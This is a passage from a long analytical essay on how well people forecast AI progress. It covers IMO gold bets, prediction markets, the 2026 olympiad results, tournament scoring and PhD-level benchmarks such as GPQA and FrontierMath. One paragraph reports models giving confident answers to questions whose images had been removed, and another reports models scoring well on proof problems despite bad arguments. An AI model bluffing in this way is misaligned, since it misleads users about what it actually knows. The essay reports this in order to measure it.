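The best-known market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, took nearly five months to settle, resolving on 9 December 2025. Its rules allowed a yes resolution only if Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so even an official IMO certificate wasn't enough by itself.

Before the bet was settled, one trader worried that one of the two men might admit he was wrong by the letter of the bet but claim that his prediction had come true in spirit. Early in 2025, others argued about whether a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 IMO would count. One thought it should if OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen the problems. Another pointed out that the bet required an AI built before the contest. Christiano agreed and said he would judge by the 2025 IMO alone.

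The exam was in July, but the market ran until December. One explanation was that a company might build a system in time but announce it later. A trader added that anyone who thought such a system was close to general human-level AI might expect its makers to keep it secret for a while.

Under Christiano's published terms, the case for resolving the question as yes was strong. Both companies said that their models had kept to the students' time limits, and each model had produced five complete proofs, so neither needed partial credit to reach the cutoff. Google had official grades. OpenAI relied on its own grading, but Christiano had been willing to accept a company's grading if it looked defensible. The main uncertainty was whether the companies had met conditions that outsiders could not inspect, such as fixing all their settings before seeing the problems.

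Christiano also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither system would have met that condition, because neither solved problem 6.

### The 2026 Olympiad

By 22 July 2026, two Chinese companies had claimed perfect scores of 42 at that year's IMO in Shanghai. Huawei claimed one for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, claimed one for its model dots-note-3.0. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), only seven of the 666 students scored full marks.

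The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that nobody was allowed to give its system hints, edit its answers or choose among several solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). These rules address several of Tao's objections if the companies followed them. A system could still write many drafts and choose among them automatically. Neither company disclosed enough about its computing or number of attempts for outsiders to compare the two.

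Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report, states that both companies' solutions went through the official process. The press got the scores from the companies' own statements, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president personally confirmed Google's result. Official grading makes the claims fairly credible, but public confirmation of both scores would be better evidence.

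Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said that four more systems scored 42 when he gave them the problems. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3. Jurnalul reported that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded these solutions. Since language models had overrated NVIDIA's proofs in the same contest, Das's scores are much weaker evidence than the official ones.

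Other tests gave different results for some of the same models. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool maker Cline, gives Kimi K3 a best score of 35, with only 3 points on problem 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23 of computing, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for about 12 cents.

The table lists the main results from both years. It omits DeepSeekMath-V2 and the formal provers because they don't have comparable scores with a known grader.

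| Year | System | Narrow or general | Public | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General | No | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | General, with olympiad material | No | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's scaffold | General | Yes | Five problems solved | Huang and Yang |
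| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing from 32 drafts | General | Yes | 13.3 | Balunović and colleagues' judges |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 42 | IMO, according to Jurnalul |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | General | In beta | 42 | IMO, according to Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra system | General, with two versions trained for proofs | Yes, after the contest | 30 | IMO graders |
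| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General | Yes | 42 | Cline's test |

NVIDIA's score is the best documented of these, because Moshkov and colleagues released the models, the training data, the code and the submitted proofs. The system got full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point on each of the other two. It found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes and made no further progress before the deadline.

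The team let the system continue after the contest. After nearly eight and a half hours of searching, it found a better attempt at problem 6, which independent mathematicians scored at 4 points. Problem 3 didn't improve, and the system was still a long way from a perfect score.

The scaffold made more difference to a weaker model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its own maker's coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn scaffold, enough to pass the gold cutoff. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with or without AutoFyn. The graders gave no partial credit, a second AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Across 18 runs, the models below the top level never solved problem 3, even with AutoFyn.

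In August 2025, the median forecast on the early Metaculus question about an open-source AI winning gold was August 2026. A month before that date, official graders gave gold to NVIDIA's system, which anyone can now download. It would still fail the Grand Challenge's rules, which require proofs in Lean. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu promised to make dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a family of three models, open-source "in the near future".

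Forecasters had expected a perfect score, though not with much confidence. In February 2026, Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* stood at 62%, and one trader said the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year. Traders also argued about the deadline. One wanted the market to close within a week of the contest, because a longer wait would give laboratories more time to train on the problems or get human help. The market's creator allowed more time because grading can be slow and the IMO might ask companies to delay their announcements.

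Some of the comments came from automated forecasting accounts and contained basic errors. One claimed that AlphaProof had nearly achieved a perfect score in 2024, although Google's system had scored 28 out of 42. Another argued more convincingly that going from gold to 42 is different from going from bronze to gold, because a perfect score requires solving the two problems that hardly any student solves. NVIDIA's result fits this argument well, since its system did what was needed for gold and scored almost nothing on the rest. If the two companies' claims are right, however, the best systems had already solved problems of that difficulty.

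In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI, gave about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO. This is consistent with 62% for a perfect score, which also requires solving the other five problems. In August the blog's author reviewed the forecast with help from two AI models and counted the milestone as decisively achieved.

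## How accurate the olympiad forecasts were

General models reached gold in July 2025, so forecasts of an AI gold by the end of that year score better the closer they were to 100%. On both scores, a lower number means a better forecast.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Brier score | Log score, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 |
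| Manifold, early price | 2022 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Manifold, after one trader sold | 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.44 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.54 |
| Even-money $500 bet | Early 2023 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Manifold | Spring 2025 | 82% | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Manifold, as one participant recalled | Just before the news | 26% | 0.55 | 1.94 |

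Yudkowsky gave a gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky's forecast scored one bit better. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* illustrated this with a play-money bet in which each man starts with 1,000 units and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 units and Christiano has 667, so Yudkowsky's opinion carries twice the weight.

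The gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament was larger. The experts gave a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the experts did better by log₂(8.6/2.3) ≈ 1.9 bits. Their Brier scores, 0.84 and 0.95, look closer because a Brier score can't be worse than 1.

Christiano did well on his other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. No AI solved it under his rules, so his Brier score was 0.0016 and his log score was 0.06 bits.

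Metaculus forecasters predicted when an open-source model would win gold. Their median was about 2029 in the summer of 2022 and July 2026 in October 2024. If NVIDIA's result in July 2026 counts as the first such gold, the 2022 median was about three years too late and the 2024 median was right to the month. If DeepSeekMath-V2 already qualified in November 2025, the 2024 median was eight months too late.

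### The tournament's other questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its 169 participants 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the institute's study of the first 38 to resolve, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

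Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Across these three results and olympiad gold, the experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

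The log scores for these four questions add up to about 9 bits for the experts and 15 for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, that 6-bit difference would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But the questions clearly weren't independent, because better language models drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated language models would have missed on every question.

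The superforecasters probably made up for their weaker AI forecasts partly on climate technology, where expecting slower change made them more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic about both technologies, but the superforecasters less so.

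Two simple algorithms did better than the individual forecasters. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Both suited the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. But a method that is very good on average can still fail completely on a memorable question. No AI had won gold by 2022, so a rule that strictly predicted no change would have put the chance at zero, for an infinite log score.

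Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians still didn't beat the trend.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on the long-range dangers deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts' lead of 1.9 bits on olympiad gold is therefore little reason to prefer their views on human extinction. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

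### Why the early forecasts were low

Forecasters may have judged how hard gold would be for a machine by its prestige among humans, for whom it is a sign of exceptional talent. Christiano, a former contestant, later thought he had overestimated how hard tasks in his own field were. But he didn't treat gold as proof of exceptional ability in a machine. He thought a system was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, because a favorable set of problems could let it win without solving the hardest one.

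Prestige can't explain why the superforecasters gave the MMLU result only a 7.2% chance, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with no medals. The difficulty of a problem for humans was of some use in predicting whether models would solve it. In 2025 both gold-standard models solved the five easier problems and failed on the one that nearly all the students failed to solve.

Extrapolation from the systems of the day explains more of the forecasting error. In early 2022 the obvious systems to watch were theorem provers, and Christiano was roughly right about what one could do by 2024. But the gold came from a different kind of system. Alexander Wei said that OpenAI had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology", in a statement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

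The trend algorithm did well in the tournament, so extrapolating was not in itself a mistake, but the forecasters needed to extrapolate from language models as well as from theorem provers. Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came four months before the tournament's forecasts closed, yet many superforecasters started forecasting unaware of it.

Steinhardt's contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. That is a little harsh, because Hypermind's forecasters were roughly right about MATH that year, though they were far off on MMLU.

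Few people in 2022 foresaw how much models would gain from using more computation to answer each question. Minerva already did this by trying each problem many times, but the large gains came with o1 in September 2024. If this oversight was an important cause of the low forecasts, forecasters who had seen reasoning models should have done better.

Forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the record was 2% when the survey began and 24% once OpenAI had announced o3. Forecasters were also close on a set of machine learning problems (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). They were too high on one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual)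 and too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

Most people in this survey had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Although AI advanced rapidly that year, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the survey than those who expected them later. Knowing what the latest systems could do seems to have mattered more than general optimism about AI.

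Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen forecasters wrote for the cybersecurity benchmark and found people citing the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend, a mistake that would have been familiar in 2022. Some also thought laboratories would be reluctant to report high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

Strict resolution criteria could also have kept forecasts low, because people may have expected models to have the mathematical ability but doubted that anyone would meet the rules. Christiano would have given 10% if the deadline had been the end of the year, which would have improved his log score by 0.32 bits, to 3.32. The rules don't explain the superforecasters' 2.3% either, unless the superforecasters read the question much more strictly than the institute, which counted the closed models' results.

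The criteria matter much more for questions that required public access. In July 2025, Manifold gave a 12% chance that a publicly available language model would win gold before 2026. The log loss of that forecast is 3.06 bits if DeepSeekMath-V2 counts and only 0.18 if it doesn't. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* avoided this problem by dropping Metaculus' open-source condition and naming a person to settle any dispute.

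Another reason for doubt was contamination, rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. In spring 2025 a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* leaned heavily towards no, although he was sure that models would manage gold on the 2025 paper by December. He expected that they would have trained on the problems by then, and that a company would claim to have filtered them out. His forecast turned out to be wrong.

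### A market that became less accurate

These explanations are about forecasts made years in advance with little information, and they fit the Manifold market badly. Its log score was 0.29 bits in spring 2025 and apparently worsened to 1.94 just before the news, although the models were improving and its traders had known about reasoning models since September 2024.

The traders who sold evidently thought that the spring price of 82% was too high, and they might have been right even though the answer was yes. Both models only just reached the cutoff. A second problem as hard as problem 6 could have left them with four complete solutions, too few for gold even in a year with a cutoff of 29. In that case, the log loss would have been 2.47 bits for the spring price and only 0.43 bits for the final price of 26%.

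Manifold's 58% scored best of the 2022 forecasts, but a single trader was able to push that price down to 40%. It was hardly the most careful forecast in the table, which is another reason for caution in interpreting the scores.

### What one result can settle

Suppose that Yudkowsky's figures are right on average, so that events like this one happen 16% of the time, and that Christiano always gives 8%. A yes moves a neutral observer one bit towards Yudkowsky, and a no moves the observer 0.13 bits towards Christiano. The average gain for Yudkowsky per question is

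0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

It would take about 130 independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in his favour (6.64 bits). Olympiad gold is only one question, and it gets so much attention partly because it surprised people, so it is a poor sample of anybody's forecasts.

The commenter on the bet who objected to doubling Yudkowsky's weight suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. That seems low for a prediction that both men published years in advance. But a factor of two assumes that each reached his number by a settled method, and Christiano said that neither had thought carefully about the question. In July 2025, another reader of the thread admitted to having lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

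Calibration is easier to see with many questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The newer expert panel

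The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that collects forecasts about AI from experts in the field, superforecasters and members of the public. Its early results suggest that experts still underestimate what models will achieve in the short run.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

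The miss is somewhat less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the section contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. On a test this small, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points to a score. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones.

A survey in April and May 2026 asked people to predict the record on METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. This measure is the length of software task, in time a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours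 and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The record had therefore doubled in less than three weeks, while all three groups had predicted at least a doubling by December.

The superforecasters are no longer always the more sceptical group. In the same survey, their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Since the previous summer, they had also revised their rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 more than the experts had (by 0.39 against 0.20 on a ten-level scale), although their rating was still slightly lower.

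The panel's long-range forecasts are harder to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. If it happens, the forecast's log-score penalty will be 0.74 bits whether the solution comes in 2026 or 2039, so the score won't show whether the experts expected it ten years too late.

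Some of the panel's questions also require forecasters to predict the panel's own later verdict. One question in the 2026 survey was whether more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute corrected its first report after the blogger titotal explained that it had misreported a question of this kind. An answer to such a question depends on both the forecaster's view of AI and a guess about colleagues, so even a perfect score would not show which of the two the forecaster had got right.

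## Forecasts of PhD-level answers and the exams that tested them

Olympiad forecasts are fairly easy to score because the contest has a fixed set of problems and a published cutoff. Forecasts that language models would match PhD students by the end of 2025 came with no set problems or cutoff, and most forecasters didn't specify which students, which questions or how much time they meant, so the closest thing to a test was a few very difficult exams.

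### The forecasts

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. She said "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" would come next, in about a year and a half, which meant the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports her forecast alongside one by Kevin Scott, her counterpart at Microsoft. Scott thought the next generation of models would probably pass PhD qualifying exams, which many students must pass before they can concentrate on a thesis. His forecast is easier to test because universities already run such exams.

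Jacob Pfau wrote the Manifold question about public models and olympiad gold. In a forum comment from about August 2024, he read the prediction markets as favouring language models to outperform PhD students in the students' own subjects before 2026. He also took a market price of 44% for a general language model winning gold by then as a sign that mathematical skill would transfer rather than be confined to specialised solvers. The price alone can't show transfer, because a laboratory can train a general model heavily on mathematics.

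Pfau's own bet was that by mid-2026 a typical science or engineering PhD student at a top-15 university would take at least half of their questions to a language model instead of to other students and colleagues. He counted only the kinds of questions such students were asking in early 2024, because the bet would otherwise be too easy to win. For example, Elena might have asked her colleagues 20 questions a week in 2024, and in 2026 still ask them those 20 but also ask a model 100 trivial ones. The model would then get 83% of her questions without getting any of the kind that Pfau counted.

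In L Rudolf L's scenario *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, published in February 2025, AI easily wins olympiad gold. The scenario's general models perform like excellent but patchy postgraduates on self-contained problems in mathematics, physics and engineering, and some students report that a model did nearly all of a basic research project for them.

OpenAI claimed to have reached the milestone when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman said that it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic, a remark quoted in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) compared the model to a helpful friend with "PhD‑level intelligence". "Any topic" is much broader than Murati's "specific tasks", and OpenAI's own figures don't fully support it. On the company's internal test of professional work in more than 40 occupations,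 GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in about half the cases.

### GPQA

The exam people cited most often in these arguments was GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in November 2023. People who had or were working towards a PhD wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely. The experts got about 65% right and the outsiders 34%, according to Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025). Questions that the web doesn't help with are useful for testing language models, because the models are trained on so much of it.

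Many of the experts' errors were slips on very hard questions, and they often accepted the official answer once they saw it. Discounting the clear slips raises their figure to 74%, according to a passage from the GPQA paper that the blogger Doug Belshaw quotes. Blind guessing gets 25%. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. On this rough model, the outsiders knew only 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. Real candidates can often rule out an option or two, so both figures are probably too high.

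GPQA has an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and a diamond set of 198. Most laboratories report their scores on the diamond set, which contains questions that experts agreed on and outsiders got wrong. GPQA reports an expert score of 81.3% on the diamond set, but choosing questions this way inflates that score.

Suppose every expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. If one expert answers 100 questions and the researchers keep only the 65 she gets right, she scores 100% on the shortened test, but a new expert would still score about 65%. OpenAI hired new experts, all with PhDs, who scored 69.7% on the diamond set.

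The table puts the human and model scores in order. The last column applies the formula for guessing.

| Who answered | Set | Score | Known, if the rest were blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from other fields, with the web | Extended | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | Extended | 39% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Opus, most common of 32 answers | Diamond | 59.5% | 46% |
| Experts | Extended | 65% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most common of 32 answers | Diamond | 67.2% | 56% |
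| PhDs hired by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% | 60% |
| Experts, without clear slips | Extended | 74% | 65% |
| o1 | Diamond | 77.3% | 70% |
| Experts, according to GPQA's makers | Diamond | 81.3% | 75% |
| Best model by the end of 2024 | Diamond | 87.7% | 84% |
| GPT-5 pro, August 2025 | Diamond | 88.4% | 85% |

OpenAI's o1 overtook the hired PhDs in September 2024, only three months after Murati's forecast. On 198 questions, however, the standard error of o1's score is about three points:

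√(0.773 × 0.227 / 198) ≈ 0.03

The PhDs' score is about as uncertain as o1's, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.4 points. o1's lead of 7.6 points is less than twice that, so it could have been partly luck. The best score at the end of the year was 18 points above the PhDs', far too many to attribute to luck.

#### Which experts, on which questions

Traders on Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* spent weeks arguing about which of these human scores a model had to beat. The question's creator had set the threshold at 74% and allowed web search, calculators and any scaffold. He said in a comment that he meant the extended set, the source of the 74% figure, but nobody was publishing results on that set. One trader thought there was about a 95% chance that o1 with web search could beat the experts on it, but less than a 25% chance that anyone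 would test this.

Another trader persuaded the creator to judge by the diamond set instead. That reopened the argument, because o1 had beaten the score of OpenAI's PhDs but not the 81.3% human score from GPQA's makers. On 30 November 2024 the market price was 85%. A few weeks later, just before the deadline, the new record exceeded every human score in the table, so it no longer mattered which one the creator used.

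Pfau thought such confusion was normal. He guessed that two thirds of the AI questions on Manifold, and a third of those on Metaculus, were ambiguous enough to move his own probability by more than 10%. Question writers often didn't specify whether a model could search the web or submit the most common of many answers. Matthew Barnett used the same bar in *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, and traders had to ask him whether o1 counted as the next major LLM.

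Metaculus forecasters on romeodean's (2024) question, *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?*, finished at 87.6%, and the result was 87.7%. OpenAI had announced o3's score before the question closed, so they could copy it. Their forecasts for the best GPQA Diamond score in the next two years, 92.8% for 2025 and 98.1% for 2026, are more informative. They show that forecasters expected GPQA to have little room left to measure improvement by the time the PhD forecasts came due.

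Scores that high would be hard to interpret. One trader put the limit of what the extended set can measure objectively at roughly 74%, because experts still disagreed with the official answer on the remaining questions without having made an obvious mistake. A model that scored 95% on the extended set would have to match some of these disputable answers. The questions have also been public since 2023, so a model might have seen the answers in training. A rise from 70% to 80% on GPQA is therefore better evidence of greater ability than a rise from 88% to 98%.

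### Exams with more subjects or harder problems

Humanity's Last Exam is much broader than GPQA. Its 2,500 questions, some with images, cover over a hundred subjects, and nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed to it. No PhD student could pass it, because nobody knows a hundred subjects, so comparing a model fairly with students would take a different student for almost every subject.

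Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* bet on the top score at the end of 2025. In May that year, they gave a 37% chance that it would exceed 50%, and by August they gave 57%. They were still very unsure, putting about 21% on a score below 40% and 19% on one above 70%, although models were by then getting nearly nine out of ten GPQA questions right. Traders evidently could infer little about how models would do on one exam from their success on another.

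FrontierMath tests a single subject, mathematics, in more depth. Its problems have short answers, and Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. By 21 December 2025, the highest scores listed on Manifold were 40.7% on the first three tiers and 18.8% on Tier 4.

Models then improved very quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 and went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Corrections to the exam may explain part of the rise from 18.8%, but they could not plausibly explain all of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, released in June as part of an update that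 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some earlier scores were probably too low, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly can be marked wrong.

CritPt is a physics test made up of unpublished research-level problems, so a model can't have memorized the solutions from a paper, as it might have with older questions. This makes CritPt a better test of reasoning than GPQA, at least until its problems leak.

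Models caught up with the easier exams first. They caught up with GPQA in 2024, but if "PhD level" means Tier 4 of FrontierMath, they were still far from it at the end of 2025, though not nine months later. A good exam score still didn't guarantee success on less familiar problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved only six of ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof.

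### What a correct answer leaves out

A high score on one of these exams shows that a model can find a checkable answer to a question someone else posed. This is a real achievement, especially since one model can beat both physicists at physics and chemists at chemistry, which no human expert does.

The question writers had already done part of a researcher's work by supplying the relevant facts and removing ambiguities. GPQA is also multiple choice, so the right answer is listed with three wrong ones. Because only the final answer is graded, a model can get full marks with a bad argument, as reasoning models had done on olympiad-style problems.

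An exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers also rewards bluffing. GPT-5 pro's 88.4% means it got about 23 of the 198 diamond questions wrong, and the score doesn't show whether it could tell which ones. OpenAI tested this kind of honesty separately by removing the images from questions about images. Its earlier model o3 gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Such answers would be worrying from a student, even one with high exam scores.

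In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist who supervises PhD students says exams come at the very start of a doctorate. His students begin research in their second year, usually with a well-defined project that is sure to work, and choose their own directions only later. He thinks language models can already do all the coursework, which puts them past the first year.

### An oral exam for GPT-5

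In September 2025, Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who writes for Computational Complexity, proposed a stricter definition, under which a PhD-level intelligence should be able to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in its field. He had in mind the oral exam in many PhD programmes, where examiners give the student a list of papers in advance and then ask questions about them. Facts matter less here because anyone can look them up.

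Fortnow tried this on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network. One proves that the algorithm is optimal for listing places in order of distance, and the other proves that it isn't optimal for finding the distances when they don't have to be put in order. GPT-5's answers were a little more technical than Fortnow would have liked, but he thought it would probably have passed. He added that a good student might work harder to find the intuitive idea behind a paper, and would later extend it.

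This is only one examiner's opinion of one conversation, and his readers gave reasons to discount it. One pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, so a model could be expected to handle the apparent contradiction. Another observed that oral exams work well for people because a person can't remember that much material without understanding it. A language model may be able to, in which case passing is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a student.

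A third reader wanted a higher standard, in which a supervisor could hand the model a paper and ask it to extend the theorem to a new case. The model would then ask the sort of questions a bright student would ask, and write a publishable paper. Fortnow had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question and had seen few others succeed. He concluded that models might have PhD-level expertise but couldn't replace the students who do the research.

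Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, predicted that neural networks would review papers better than most human reviewers by the end of 2025. In May 2025, the Manifold market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* stood at 70%. Pfau, who created it, planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 to compare models with the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Ngo would consider whether people preferred the models' reviews and whether the models were good at spotting important errors. If the models met only one of these criteria, the market would resolve at 50%.

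This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. After a quick look through reviews of rejected papers, Pfau estimated that more than a tenth contained no substantial comment on the content. Some reviewers were also already using language models, so he had to specify the most recent conference where humans wrote the reviews.

One trader objected to judging reviewers by the median, because much of the value of peer review lies in catching the rare paper with a serious flaw. Suppose that 20 papers out of 1,000 contain a fatal error. A reviewer who never finds one would still correctly judge the other 980 to be free of fatal errors, and may write more helpful comments than a busy human on all 1,000. Pfau agreed that whether reviewers catch such errors was probably the more important question, but Ngo had answered a different one. The objection also applies to exams, because an average score gives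 the same weight to a trivial mistake as to one that would ruin a year's work.

### Which forecasts came true

Nearly all of the forecasts were right on one reasonable reading and wrong, or at least unproven, on another.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Came true if it means | Did not clearly come true if it means |
|---|---|---|
| Murati: PhD level on specific tasks | Exam questions in three sciences | Original research |
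| Scott: passing PhD qualifying exams (no date given) | Discussing set papers, on Fortnow's trial | Passing a university's own exam |
| Markets, as Pfau read them: beating PhD students in their own subject | Exam questions in three sciences | Open problems that the students work on |
| L Rudolf L: patchy postgraduate-level work | Solving many self-contained problems | Doing a student's research project |
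| Altman: an expert in any topic | A good conversation about recent papers | Matching experts in every field |

Murati's forecast did best, partly because PhD-level performance on one task would arguably have fulfilled it. Models were outscoring PhDs on GPQA more than a year before her date, so her forecast was too cautious about exams, just as most of the olympiad forecasts were too cautious about gold.

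L Rudolf L was the most precise about what models would be able to do. The scores of 88% on GPQA and 18.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier fit his description of patchy postgraduate-level performance. But almost any mixture of successes and failures would have fitted it, so he deserves less credit than someone who had named an exam and a score. He was also slightly too optimistic in predicting that models would win olympiad gold with ease, since two models scored exactly at the gold cutoff.

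The forecast that Pfau took from the markets is the hardest to judge, because "outperform PhD students in their own subject" sounds like a claim about research but could also mean answering difficult questions with known answers. Under the second reading, models had met the forecast in biology, physics and chemistry a year early. Exam results can't show whether models also outperform doctoral students on the unanswered questions they work on from day to day.

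## Language models and PhD students on real research tasks

Few tests of language models on real research tasks have included a student for comparison. Some results published in 2026 are for models from 2024 or 2025, so the date of the model matters more than the date of the paper.

### Literature reviews

The earliest direct comparison used questions like those students answer when they start on a new topic. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches a large collection of scientific papers, drafts an answer with citations, then criticises and revises the draft. Twelve PhD students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote questions about recent work in their own specialities and answered them, which took 56 minutes on average. They could use search engines but not language models.

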